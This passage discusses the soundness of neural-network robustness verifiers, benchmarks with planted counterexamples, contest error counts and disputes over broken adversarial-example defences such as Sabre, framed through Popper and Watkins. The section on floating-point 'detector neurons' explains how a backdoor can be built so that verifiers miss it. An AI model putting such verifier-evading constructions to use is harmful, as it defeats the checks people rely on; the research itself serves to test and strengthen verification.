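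The defence can still be too slow to run. If Kaulen's CNN-7 used α,β-CROWN for the check at 2/255, at least 6.58% of the CIFAR-10 test images would be undecided after 1,000 seconds.

Faster checks give only part of the guarantee. If the system flags an input only when an attack such as PGD finds an adversarial example, every flag is justified, but the system misses some inputs it should flag. If it instead flags every input that a verifier that only computes bounds cannot certify, every unflagged input is robust, but some flagged inputs are robust too. The two versions differ on an input exactly when the attack finds no adversarial example and the verifier finds no proof.

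## Certificates refuted by counterexamples

Anyone who relies on a certificate accepts two universal claims. One is the pointwise claim itself, and the other is that the verifier is sound:

∀q: if V declares q proved, then q is true,

where V is the verifier and q is any pointwise claim that someone might give it.

The soundness claim covers an unlimited number of possible networks, so nobody can check them one by one. Mathematicians can prove that an algorithm is sound, as they have for interval arithmetic, but the program that implements it may still contain mistakes.

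An adversarial example inside a certified set refutes both claims at once. It shows that q is false, and since V declared q proved, V is not sound. This does more damage than an ordinary successful attack, because the mistake behind one false certificate may have produced others. Until someone finds the cause, none of the verifier's certificates counts as a proof. (Randomized smoothing is an exception, since it allows for a small rate of false certificates.)

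The same problem arises for each of a verifier's bounding rules, such as the interval rule for ReLUs, because each rule must hold for every possible input range. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a system that generates such rules automatically. It tests a finite sample of cases to estimate how far a candidate rule is from being sound, but uses a separate program, ProveSound, to decide whether the rule is sound, because soundness must hold across infinitely many cases.

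### When certified accuracy exceeds an attack's bound

For the same model, images and perturbation sets, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. Suppose a verifier reports 62% certified accuracy on 10,000 images, and an attack leaves only 60% correctly classified. Then at least 200 images have both a certificate and an adversarial example, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

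The totals can also hide an error. If the verifier certifies 50% and 60% survive the attack, some certified images may still be among those the attack broke. The comparison therefore has to be made image by image:

1. Confirm that both programs used the same weights, images, labels and ε. Some software rescales pixel values, which changes what a given ε means.
2. List the images that have both a certificate and an adversarial example.
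3. Check that each adversarial example is valid.
4. Run a valid one through the network and compare the value of each unit with the range that the verifier calculated for it. The first value outside its range points to the faulty rule. If every value is inside, the mistake is probably in the final comparison of scores or in how the verifier split the set.

ACT, a verifier in the VNN-COMP 2026 contest, makes a similar comparison automatically. According to Ladner and colleagues, it runs sample inputs through the network and checks the results against its own bounds. DelBugV shrinks a network that triggers a bug to the smallest part that still triggers it. As *SoundnessBench* points out, DelBugV helps only after someone has found such a network.

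Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier based on Lipschitz bounds that Leino and colleagues had published in 2021. They trained an ordinary network that classified 98.45% of handwritten digits correctly, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The halving and doubling cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. The certifier nevertheless reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for total changes to an image of up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. Even if these include all 155 images that the network had misclassified from the start, its robust accuracy is at most about 13%.

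The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. To estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights and rescales it to length 1. The safeguard adds one billionth to the vector's length before the program divides by it. When the weights are so small that the length is less than a billionth, the estimate is too low, which makes the certified distance too large.

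Tobler and colleagues found two more errors in the same program:

- It certified any input for which every label had the same score. Such an input lies exactly on the boundary between labels, where the smallest change can alter the answer. A gradient search found inputs of this kind for all three of the image classifiers they tried.
- In a toy network with one input and two tiny weights, of about ±1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, rounding produced a Lipschitz bound of 0. A bound of 0 means that no change to the input can affect the scores, so the program certified every answer at every distance. In fact the answer changes when the input crosses zero.

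### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Comparing certificates with attacks exposes a false certificate only if an attack succeeds. A false certificate can therefore go unnoticed where attacks fail, which is where certificates are most valuable. *SoundnessBench* addresses this by planting adversarial examples, so that the robustness claims being tested are known to be false. Unlike the examples planted in the binarization test, which an attack is meant to find, these must stay hidden from attacks, because many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof.

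The benchmark's developers built each network as follows:

1. They drew 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers each, gave them random labels, and made sure that their perturbation sets did not overlap.
2. For ten of the inputs, they picked a random point near a corner of the perturbation set, with every number moved up or down by at least 98% of ε.
3. They trained the network to give each of these points the wrong label, but only by a small margin. Larger margins made the points easier for attacks to find.
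4. At the same time, they trained the network to resist PGD everywhere else. Training on new altered inputs tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so they kept reusing the 300 most recent.
5. They attacked the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted case in which an attack succeeded.

Of 260 planned cases, 206 remained, across 25 of the 26 networks. In the two networks the developers examined more closely, where ε was 0.5 and 0.2, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away, respectively, from an input the network classified correctly. The other ten inputs for each network have no planted example, so a verifier's developers cannot assume that every claim is false.

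A verifier that declares any of the 206 claims proved has made a mistake. The percentages in *SoundnessBench* correspond to these numbers of false certificates:

| Verifier | False certificates | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
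| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh (10), vision transformer (19) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculate bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. In these networks it did not, so the library produced wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers used the planted examples to find and fix the mistake. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program works with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

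The shared library matters because contests check verifiers mainly by comparing their answers. When α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on a false claim about one of these networks, they were repeating the same mistake, so their agreement was no evidence that the claim was true.

The zeros in the table are weak evidence of soundness, because a program that always answers "unknown" would also get zeros. The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT could not run the vision transformers. PyRAT also found none of the planted examples and gave no answer on any of the false claims it tried.

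### Marabou in 2023

A case from the 2023 contest shows why benchmarks need claims with known answers. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a set of claims about vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, and Marabou reported proving all of them. According to *SoundnessBench*, these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

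The other verifiers failed to prove the same claims, but that did not contradict Marabou, since a better verifier might have proved all of them. Only a counterexample could have shown during the contest that one of Marabou's proofs was false, and nobody had one.

The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. ACT declared all 200 claims proved, the next-best verifier proved 123, and no verifier refuted any. ACT may be right, but the contest had no way to check this and awarded it full points.

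### Error counts at VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues list "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for the contest's main track, where CE stands for counterexample. Their results for individual benchmarks show where these errors occurred:

| Verifier | Errors | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
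| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Manino's translated formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | shifted images of digits (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Manino's translated formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The category mixes three kinds of error:

- The verifier declares a false claim proved.
- It reports a violation that does not exist.
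- It reports a real violation but submits an invalid counterexample, or none.

Only the first kind shows that a verifier's proofs are unsound. Agate's errors seem to be mostly of the third kind. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it submitted, and the contest accepted none of them. Among the sentence classifiers, 662 claims were false and Agate had 661 errors. Elsewhere, at least 14 of its errors concerned claims that α,β-CROWN had proved, so these were false alarms if those proofs are right. The published totals do not show which kinds α,β-CROWN's single error and NeuralSAT's 94 were.

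The count can also miss unsound answers. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs a network can produce, and declares a claim proved if all the outputs it has found are acceptable. Failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists, and SobolBox's developer, Sarthak Das, describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The contest credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including nine on the image-generation benchmark, one more than any other verifier received there.

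A record with no errors is therefore hard to interpret. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It came second in the contest with 3,108 correct answers and no recorded errors. Of its answers, 1,947 were claims of proof, and only a valid counterexample could have exposed a mistake in one of them.

Benchmarks with known answers avoid this difficulty. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that every claim in that year's version of SoundnessBench was false, so any proof a verifier reported probably indicated a bug. The 2026 organizers plan to explore scoring verifiers against known answers where they exist.

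### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Even a bug-free verifier can issue a certificate that is false for the deployed network, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every step.

Szász and colleagues illustrate this with a short sum:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. Evaluated from left to right, it is also 1 in double precision, but 0 in single precision, which many networks use. Single-precision numbers from 2²⁴ (16,777,216) upwards are at least two apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ has no effect. The order of the terms matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in either format.

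The researchers built this sum into a network as a *detector neuron*, a unit whose output depends on how the computer does arithmetic. They added it to a classifier of handwritten digits, along with a backdoor made of extra units that change the answer when the detector outputs 0. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. A verifier that works in double precision gets 1 for the sum and so misses the backdoor. Its certificate can therefore be false for the network in use, even if it is true for the network computed in exact arithmetic.

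Other detectors respond to the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software and even the batch size. On the same graphics processor, one such network scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time. The hardest detector to handle adds 512 ones, then a very large number, then subtracts the large number. The result is 512 in that order, but 0 if the large number comes first, because rounding then removes every 1.

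Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on four such backdoors. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based one, and six also missed another. The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order of addition a complex system might use.

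These results refute the claim that the verifiers are sound for deployed networks, but not, in general, the claim that they are sound for exact arithmetic, which is what the developers set out to prove. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the deployed system to be sound in practice. For example, if the system always adds numbers in one known order, interval bounds calculated in that order and at the system's precision also cover its rounding errors.

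Two earlier attacks, both from 2021, depended on more specific weaknesses. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the optimization software that some verifiers use, so their attack does not work on verifiers that only propagate bounds. Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

One way to guard against software bugs is to prove that the verifier is correct. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies an answer, no input within the given distance changes it. The proof covers every network the program accepts, namely fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms.

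The proof required replacing a standard algorithm. The older certifier's method for estimating a layer's stretch approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an unsafe bound. Its replacement, Gram iteration, approaches the true value from above, so every intermediate result is safe. The program also calculates with exact fractions.

These changes barely affected the number of certificates. For total changes of up to 0.3, the new certifier certified 95.74% of 10,000 test digits, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program on the same network. But it was slower. Calculating the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. After that, each certificate took about eight milliseconds.

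The proof uses some facts about matrices and vectors without deriving them, including the standard Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It also treats the network as exact, an acknowledged limitation.

Toby Murray, who had helped write the verified certifier, used this gap to refute some of the certificates in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Murray first found counterexamples for the certifier's three original networks, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual distances found none.

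Murray then changed the networks. In the one for handwritten digits, every unit in the last hidden layer received an extra 1,000,000, and the output layer subtracted the effect. In exact arithmetic, these changes almost cancel. In single precision, the large values make the rounding errors about a million times bigger, and these errors remain after the subtraction. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same method refuted 204 certificates for a network that recognizes clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

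### Allowing for rounding

The floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the Lipschitz constant of the network in exact arithmetic and separately calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set. An image gets a certificate only if its margin covers both the score change bounded by that constant and the rounding error.

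The new certifier rejects every certificate that Murray's counterexamples refuted. It also certifies somewhat fewer images, though the loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors of a network before deployment recovers most of that loss.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but ran the experiments with a separate, unverified Python program. The theory also assumes that the computer follows a standard method of rounding. Murray developed both the proofs and the Python program with AI tools. Rocq can check the steps of a proof regardless of who wrote them, but it can't check whether the definitions and theorems match their intended meaning, so Murray reviewed those by hand.

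### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers produce a proof of each answer that a separate program can check. For the earlier network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, such a proof could consist of a split at x = 0 and a lower bound of 0.5 on y for each half. The checker would confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and recalculate both bounds, without using any information about how the verifier chose the split.

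With this method, a certificate is valid as long as the checker is correct, even though the verifier may contain bugs that affect other networks. Contest organizers could then check reported proofs as they already check counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. The main drawbacks are that proofs can be extremely long and that existing methods are tied to particular verifiers.

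None of these methods removes the need to trust something:

| Method | What has a machine-checked proof | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verifier | nothing | the program and its libraries; that rounding in the deployed network does no harm |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | the program | Dafny; the assumed facts; that rounding does no harm |
| Murray's certifier | the theory, including rounding | Rocq; the assumed facts; the Python program; that the computer rounds as assumed |
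| Proof-producing verifier | each certificate | the checker; usually that rounding does no harm |

A proof checker, like a verifier, can be unsound, because it might accept an invalid proof. Someone could prove the checker correct with another program, but that program could also be unsound, so the regress does not end. Each step can, however, replace a large program with a smaller one. Small checkers are easier to inspect, and several teams can write their own. A false certificate would then have to pass all of them, which is unlikely unless they share a mistake, as the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did through auto_LiRPA.

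## From one broken model to claims about a method

Researchers who publish a defence usually want to recommend a method, so they claim more than that the one network they trained is robust. Three larger claims are common:

- Every model trained this way is robust.
- This method can produce a robust model.
- Every defence can be broken.

Here a model counts as robust if its robust accuracy reaches a stated figure, such as 60% at ε = 2/255. *Breaking* a model means finding adversarial examples for enough test images to show that its true robust accuracy is below that figure.

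### Every model and some model

The claim about every model is open-ended because it covers networks nobody has trained yet, on photographs nobody has taken. Popper's asymmetry therefore applies in its original form: one broken model refutes the claim, but no number of robust models, even certified ones, can prove it. A developer can make the claim finite by fixing the training data, the network's design and, say, 1,000 random seeds for training. Someone could then train all 1,000 networks and try to certify each one.

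A proof can sometimes cover an unlimited class of models. For example, Cohen and colleagues' theorem about randomized smoothing holds for every classifier. But the theorem only gives the size of each certificate. It doesn't prove a general claim about accuracy, because the number of images with a large enough certificate depends on the data and the training.

"This method can produce a robust model" is an existential claim, so one certified model verifies it. Kaulen's CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, so if the verifier's proofs are sound, Kaulen's training method can produce a network that is at least 60% robust. Breaking another network trained the same way would not change this. Without a certified network, even a thousand broken ones would not refute the claim, because the next one might be robust. Failed attacks cannot verify the claim either, since they give only an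 upper bound on robust accuracy.

Popper considered an existential statement untestable on its own but testable as part of a larger theory. His example in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. According to Popper, every search for it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from a theory, so chemists knew what to look for. The developer of a defence can similarly publish a recipe that specifies the data, design, length of training and expected accuracy. "Anyone who follows this recipe will get at least 60%" is a general prediction, and a failed replication counts against it.

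### Watkins on "all-and-some" statements

"Every defence can be broken" combines both kinds of claim. It means that for every defence, some set of altered images breaks it. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), called statements of this form "all-and-some" statements. One example is "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". Dissolving sugar in water confirms this only for sugar. Failing to dissolve gold doesn't refute it, because someone may still find a solvent for gold. Watkins concluded that observations can neither verify nor falsify such a statement.

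Some all-and-some statements escape this verdict. Watkins compared "Everybody has a mother" with "Everybody has a soul-mate". If we specify that a mother is someone to whom a person was once joined by an umbilical cord, we know where to look, and we could in principle trace someone's life back to a test tube and find no mother. Nobody knows where to look for a soul-mate, so failing to find one proves nothing. Mongin (1986) points out in *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* that Watkins's conclusion applies only when the statement ranges over an infinite domain.

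The claim that every defence can be broken is easier to refute when it specifies which perturbations are allowed. "Every defence can be broken by changes of at most 8/255" limits the search for each test image to a finite set. "Every defence can be fooled somehow" sets no such limit, so even if a model is certified at 8/255, someone who believes the claim can still point to larger changes, rotations or stickers.

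In *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, Hempel (1958) replied to Watkins that some statements mixing "all" and "some" are falsifiable, in certain cases with the help of a separate universal hypothesis. Watkins had made the related observation that "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts "Gold is insoluble". A chemist cannot establish that gold is insoluble by trying solvents one by one, but a certificate proves the corresponding statement about a model, that no change in the perturbation set will make it misclassify a given image.

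Attacks and certificates therefore bear on the three claims as follows:

| Claim | What attacks can do | What sound certificates add |
|---|---|---|
| Every model trained this way is robust | refute it | nothing decisive |
| This method can produce a robust model | neither verify nor refute it | can verify it |
| Every defence can be broken | neither verify nor refute it | can refute it |

The number of certificates needed to refute the last claim depends on what "broken" means. If it means that every defence fails on every image, a certificate for one image is enough. If it means that every defence fails on at least one test image, the critic needs a model with a certificate for every test image, and CNN-7 is far short of that. If it means that every published robustness figure will turn out to be too high, one correct certified accuracy refutes it.

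Past attacks make the claim look plausible. In the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reports breaking more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. But these are only individual cases, and attackers may choose defences that look weak.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents could break defences without human help. The strongest group of agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4, broke 87% of simplified exercises but only 37% of defences with real research code. The other 63% may be just as weak, since a better attacker might break them.

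Watkins thought that unfalsifiable all-and-some doctrines could still be useful in research. A scientist who believes that every event has a cause keeps looking for one after several failures. The belief that every defence can be broken similarly keeps attackers looking for an attack after earlier ones have failed.

### Sabre

Diallo and Patras (2024) presented *Sabre* at IEEE S&P, one of the main computer security conferences. This defence filters and reconstructs each image to remove adversarial noise before it reaches a classifier. On 6 May 2024, shortly before the conference, Carlini (2024) reported in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that correcting one line of the evaluation code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

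Some of the published figures were suspect even without an attack. Diallo and Patras reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.5. At that setting an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can get more than about a tenth of them right. In another test, Sabre was 83% accurate on unaltered images and 94% accurate under attack, so the attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged.

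The authors replied that Sabre removes noise, which makes it more accurate. Carlini answered that the evaluation is still flawed. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so an attack is very weak if the model gets more answers right under it than on unchanged images.

Carlini's paper and blog post follow the defence through several versions:

| Version of the code | Carlini's one-line correction | Robust accuracy afterwards |
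|---|---|---|
| Original release | remove a wrapper around the filtering step | 0% |
| First revision, with a new rounding step | add a wrapper around the rounding step | below baseline levels |
| Revision of late May 2024 | leave out one line during the attack | 0% |

The wrapper implements BPDA, a technique for steps that have no useful gradient. The program runs the step as usual but calculates the gradient as if the step were simpler, often as if it left the image unchanged. In the original code, the wrapper surrounded a filter whose real gradient was usable, so the attack followed a poor substitute. The first revision lacked the wrapper around a rounding step, which needed it because rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

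Both corrections change only the gradient the attacker follows, not the model's prediction on any image, so the resulting adversarial examples count against the defence as released. The attacker can also legitimately leave out a line of the model's code while searching for altered images, provided they then test those images on the complete model.

The rounding step was new, and the paper had not described it. In the code that Carlini quotes, the number of decimal places depends on ε. At ε = 0.3, a common setting for handwritten digits, the formula gives zero decimals, so exact rounding would turn every pixel into 0 or 1 and undo any permitted change to a purely black or white pixel. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the formula gives one decimal, so the boundaries between rounded values are 0.1 apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker could push about 63% of them across a boundary.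 Rounding would therefore protect digits much better than photographs.

Diallo and Patras responded several times. After the first break, they said the released code had been incomplete and supplied the version with rounding. They said they had left rounding out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and space was short. After the second break, they said the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10.

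Carlini then emailed them six times over six weeks but received neither the adjustment nor a description of it. Appealing to the conference's programme chairs did not help. The new code arrived in late May, after Carlini had published, with about 300 lines changed and again no documentation. Carlini updated the paper on 27 May and 1 July, and traces the flawed evaluations to between one and three bugs. The number presumably depends on which versions of the code one counts as Sabre.

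### Popper's rule against ad hoc rescue

Popper knew that anyone can protect a theory from refutation. Conventionalists, who regarded the laws of nature as human conventions, had described several ways to do it. A scientist can add an auxiliary hypothesis, change a definition, or question the experimenter's reliability or the theorist's competence. These moves are all logically permissible, so Popper proposed a rule of method in section 20 of the book that scientists should decide not to save their theories in these ways.

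This rule still allows auxiliary hypotheses that make the theory more testable. Popper approved of Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, under which, in its simplest form, no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. He contrasted it with a hypothesis by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. After Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the earth's motion on the speed of light and found none, FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that moving objects contract by just enough to hide the effect.

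Popper first wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. He admitted in a later footnote that this was a mistake, but still considered the hypothesis less testable than Einstein's special relativity. A rescue can therefore be more or less ad hoc.

Sabre's rounding step does badly by this standard. In Carlini's account, the step added no new prediction, such as robustness at a larger ε, and made the original claim harder to test. Readers of the paper could no longer tell what Sabre consisted of, so its developers could answer any successful attack by saying the attacked code lacked a necessary part.

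Carlini argued that if the rounding step is unnecessary, the defence should have survived without it, which it did not. If the step is necessary, he argued, the paper should have described it.

The revised code was still a specific program that anyone could attack, and Carlini did. Under Popper's rule, a changed theory is a new theory that scientists must examine from the beginning. On this view, the first revision of Sabre deserved its own test, but the experiments in the paper were not evidence for it. Treating the revised program as the one the conference had accepted would be an evasion.

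The weeks in which the authors had announced a further fix but not supplied it are harder to defend, because nobody could test that version. Popper thought that scientists may disregard a bare appeal to derivations that someone will discover later, and a promise of future code is much the same.

If a revision survives the attack that prompted it, that is only weak evidence that it is robust. Its developers built it to stop that attack, so it would probably survive whether or not it was robust. A severe test would need a new attack, designed with full knowledge of the revised code.

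Murray's certifier for floating-point networks is a better example of a revision. It accounts for rounding, so each certificate covers the network as a computer runs it, and counterexamples that arise from rounding can also refute the certificate. This makes each certificate more testable, as Popper's rule requires.

Developers can also openly narrow their claim. If a critic breaks a defence at 8/255, its developers might then claim robustness only at 2/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, this reduces the perturbation set from at most about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to at most about 10²¹⁴⁷, so the new claim is less testable. The change is not evasive if the developers say that they have withdrawn the old claim and evaluate the new one properly.

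### What a break leaves untouched

The defender can reasonably appeal to Duhem's point that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. A defence combines an idea, such as filtering out adversarial noise, with a program, a training run and many settings. A break shows that this combination fails. The program may contain a mistake, and a correct implementation of the same idea may work.

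What one broken model shows about a method depends on where the mistake is. If the mistake is in the implementation of the defence, the critic has attacked something other than what the paper describes, and the corrected model should be tested again. If it is in the attack used to evaluate the defence, correcting it removes the evidence for robustness without changing the defence. Carlini found mistakes in the attacks used to evaluate Sabre. Diallo and Patras replied that the released code was incomplete, which would put the mistake in the implementation. But if their original experiments included the rounding step, their published figures were for a defence that the paper did not fully describe.

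Strictly, no number of breaks can refute the claim that some version of Sabre's idea works. But the possibility that a future version will succeed is not evidence for the idea. Watkins gives the example of a researcher looking for a cure for a disease. Three years of failure can refute the hypothesis that three years of hard research would find a cure, but no amount of failure can refute the hypothesis that a cure exists. Watkins adds that persisting despite repeated failure sometimes leads to success in science.

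Further evidence can indicate that the fault is in the method rather than the code. If independent teams write their own versions and all of them break, a coding mistake becomes a less likely explanation. The k-winners-take-all defence is a modest example, since attacks broke two different networks that used it. A proof can rule out every version at once. The argument about grey rectangles shows that no implementation of Sabre, or of any other defence, could reach 60% on handwritten digits at ε = 0.5.

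The break itself can also be faulty. Popper's rule allows for this, because it lets scientists reject an experiment on the strength of a counter-experiment. For example, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' first attack on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence changed inputs by more than the permitted amount. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that the changes were up to 20 times the limit (160/255 instead of 8/255), and that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" against attacks within the limit.

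Anyone could check this objection by measuring the altered images, and Zhang and colleagues accepted it. Their corrected attack still reduced accuracy to about what a classifier would get by giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label.
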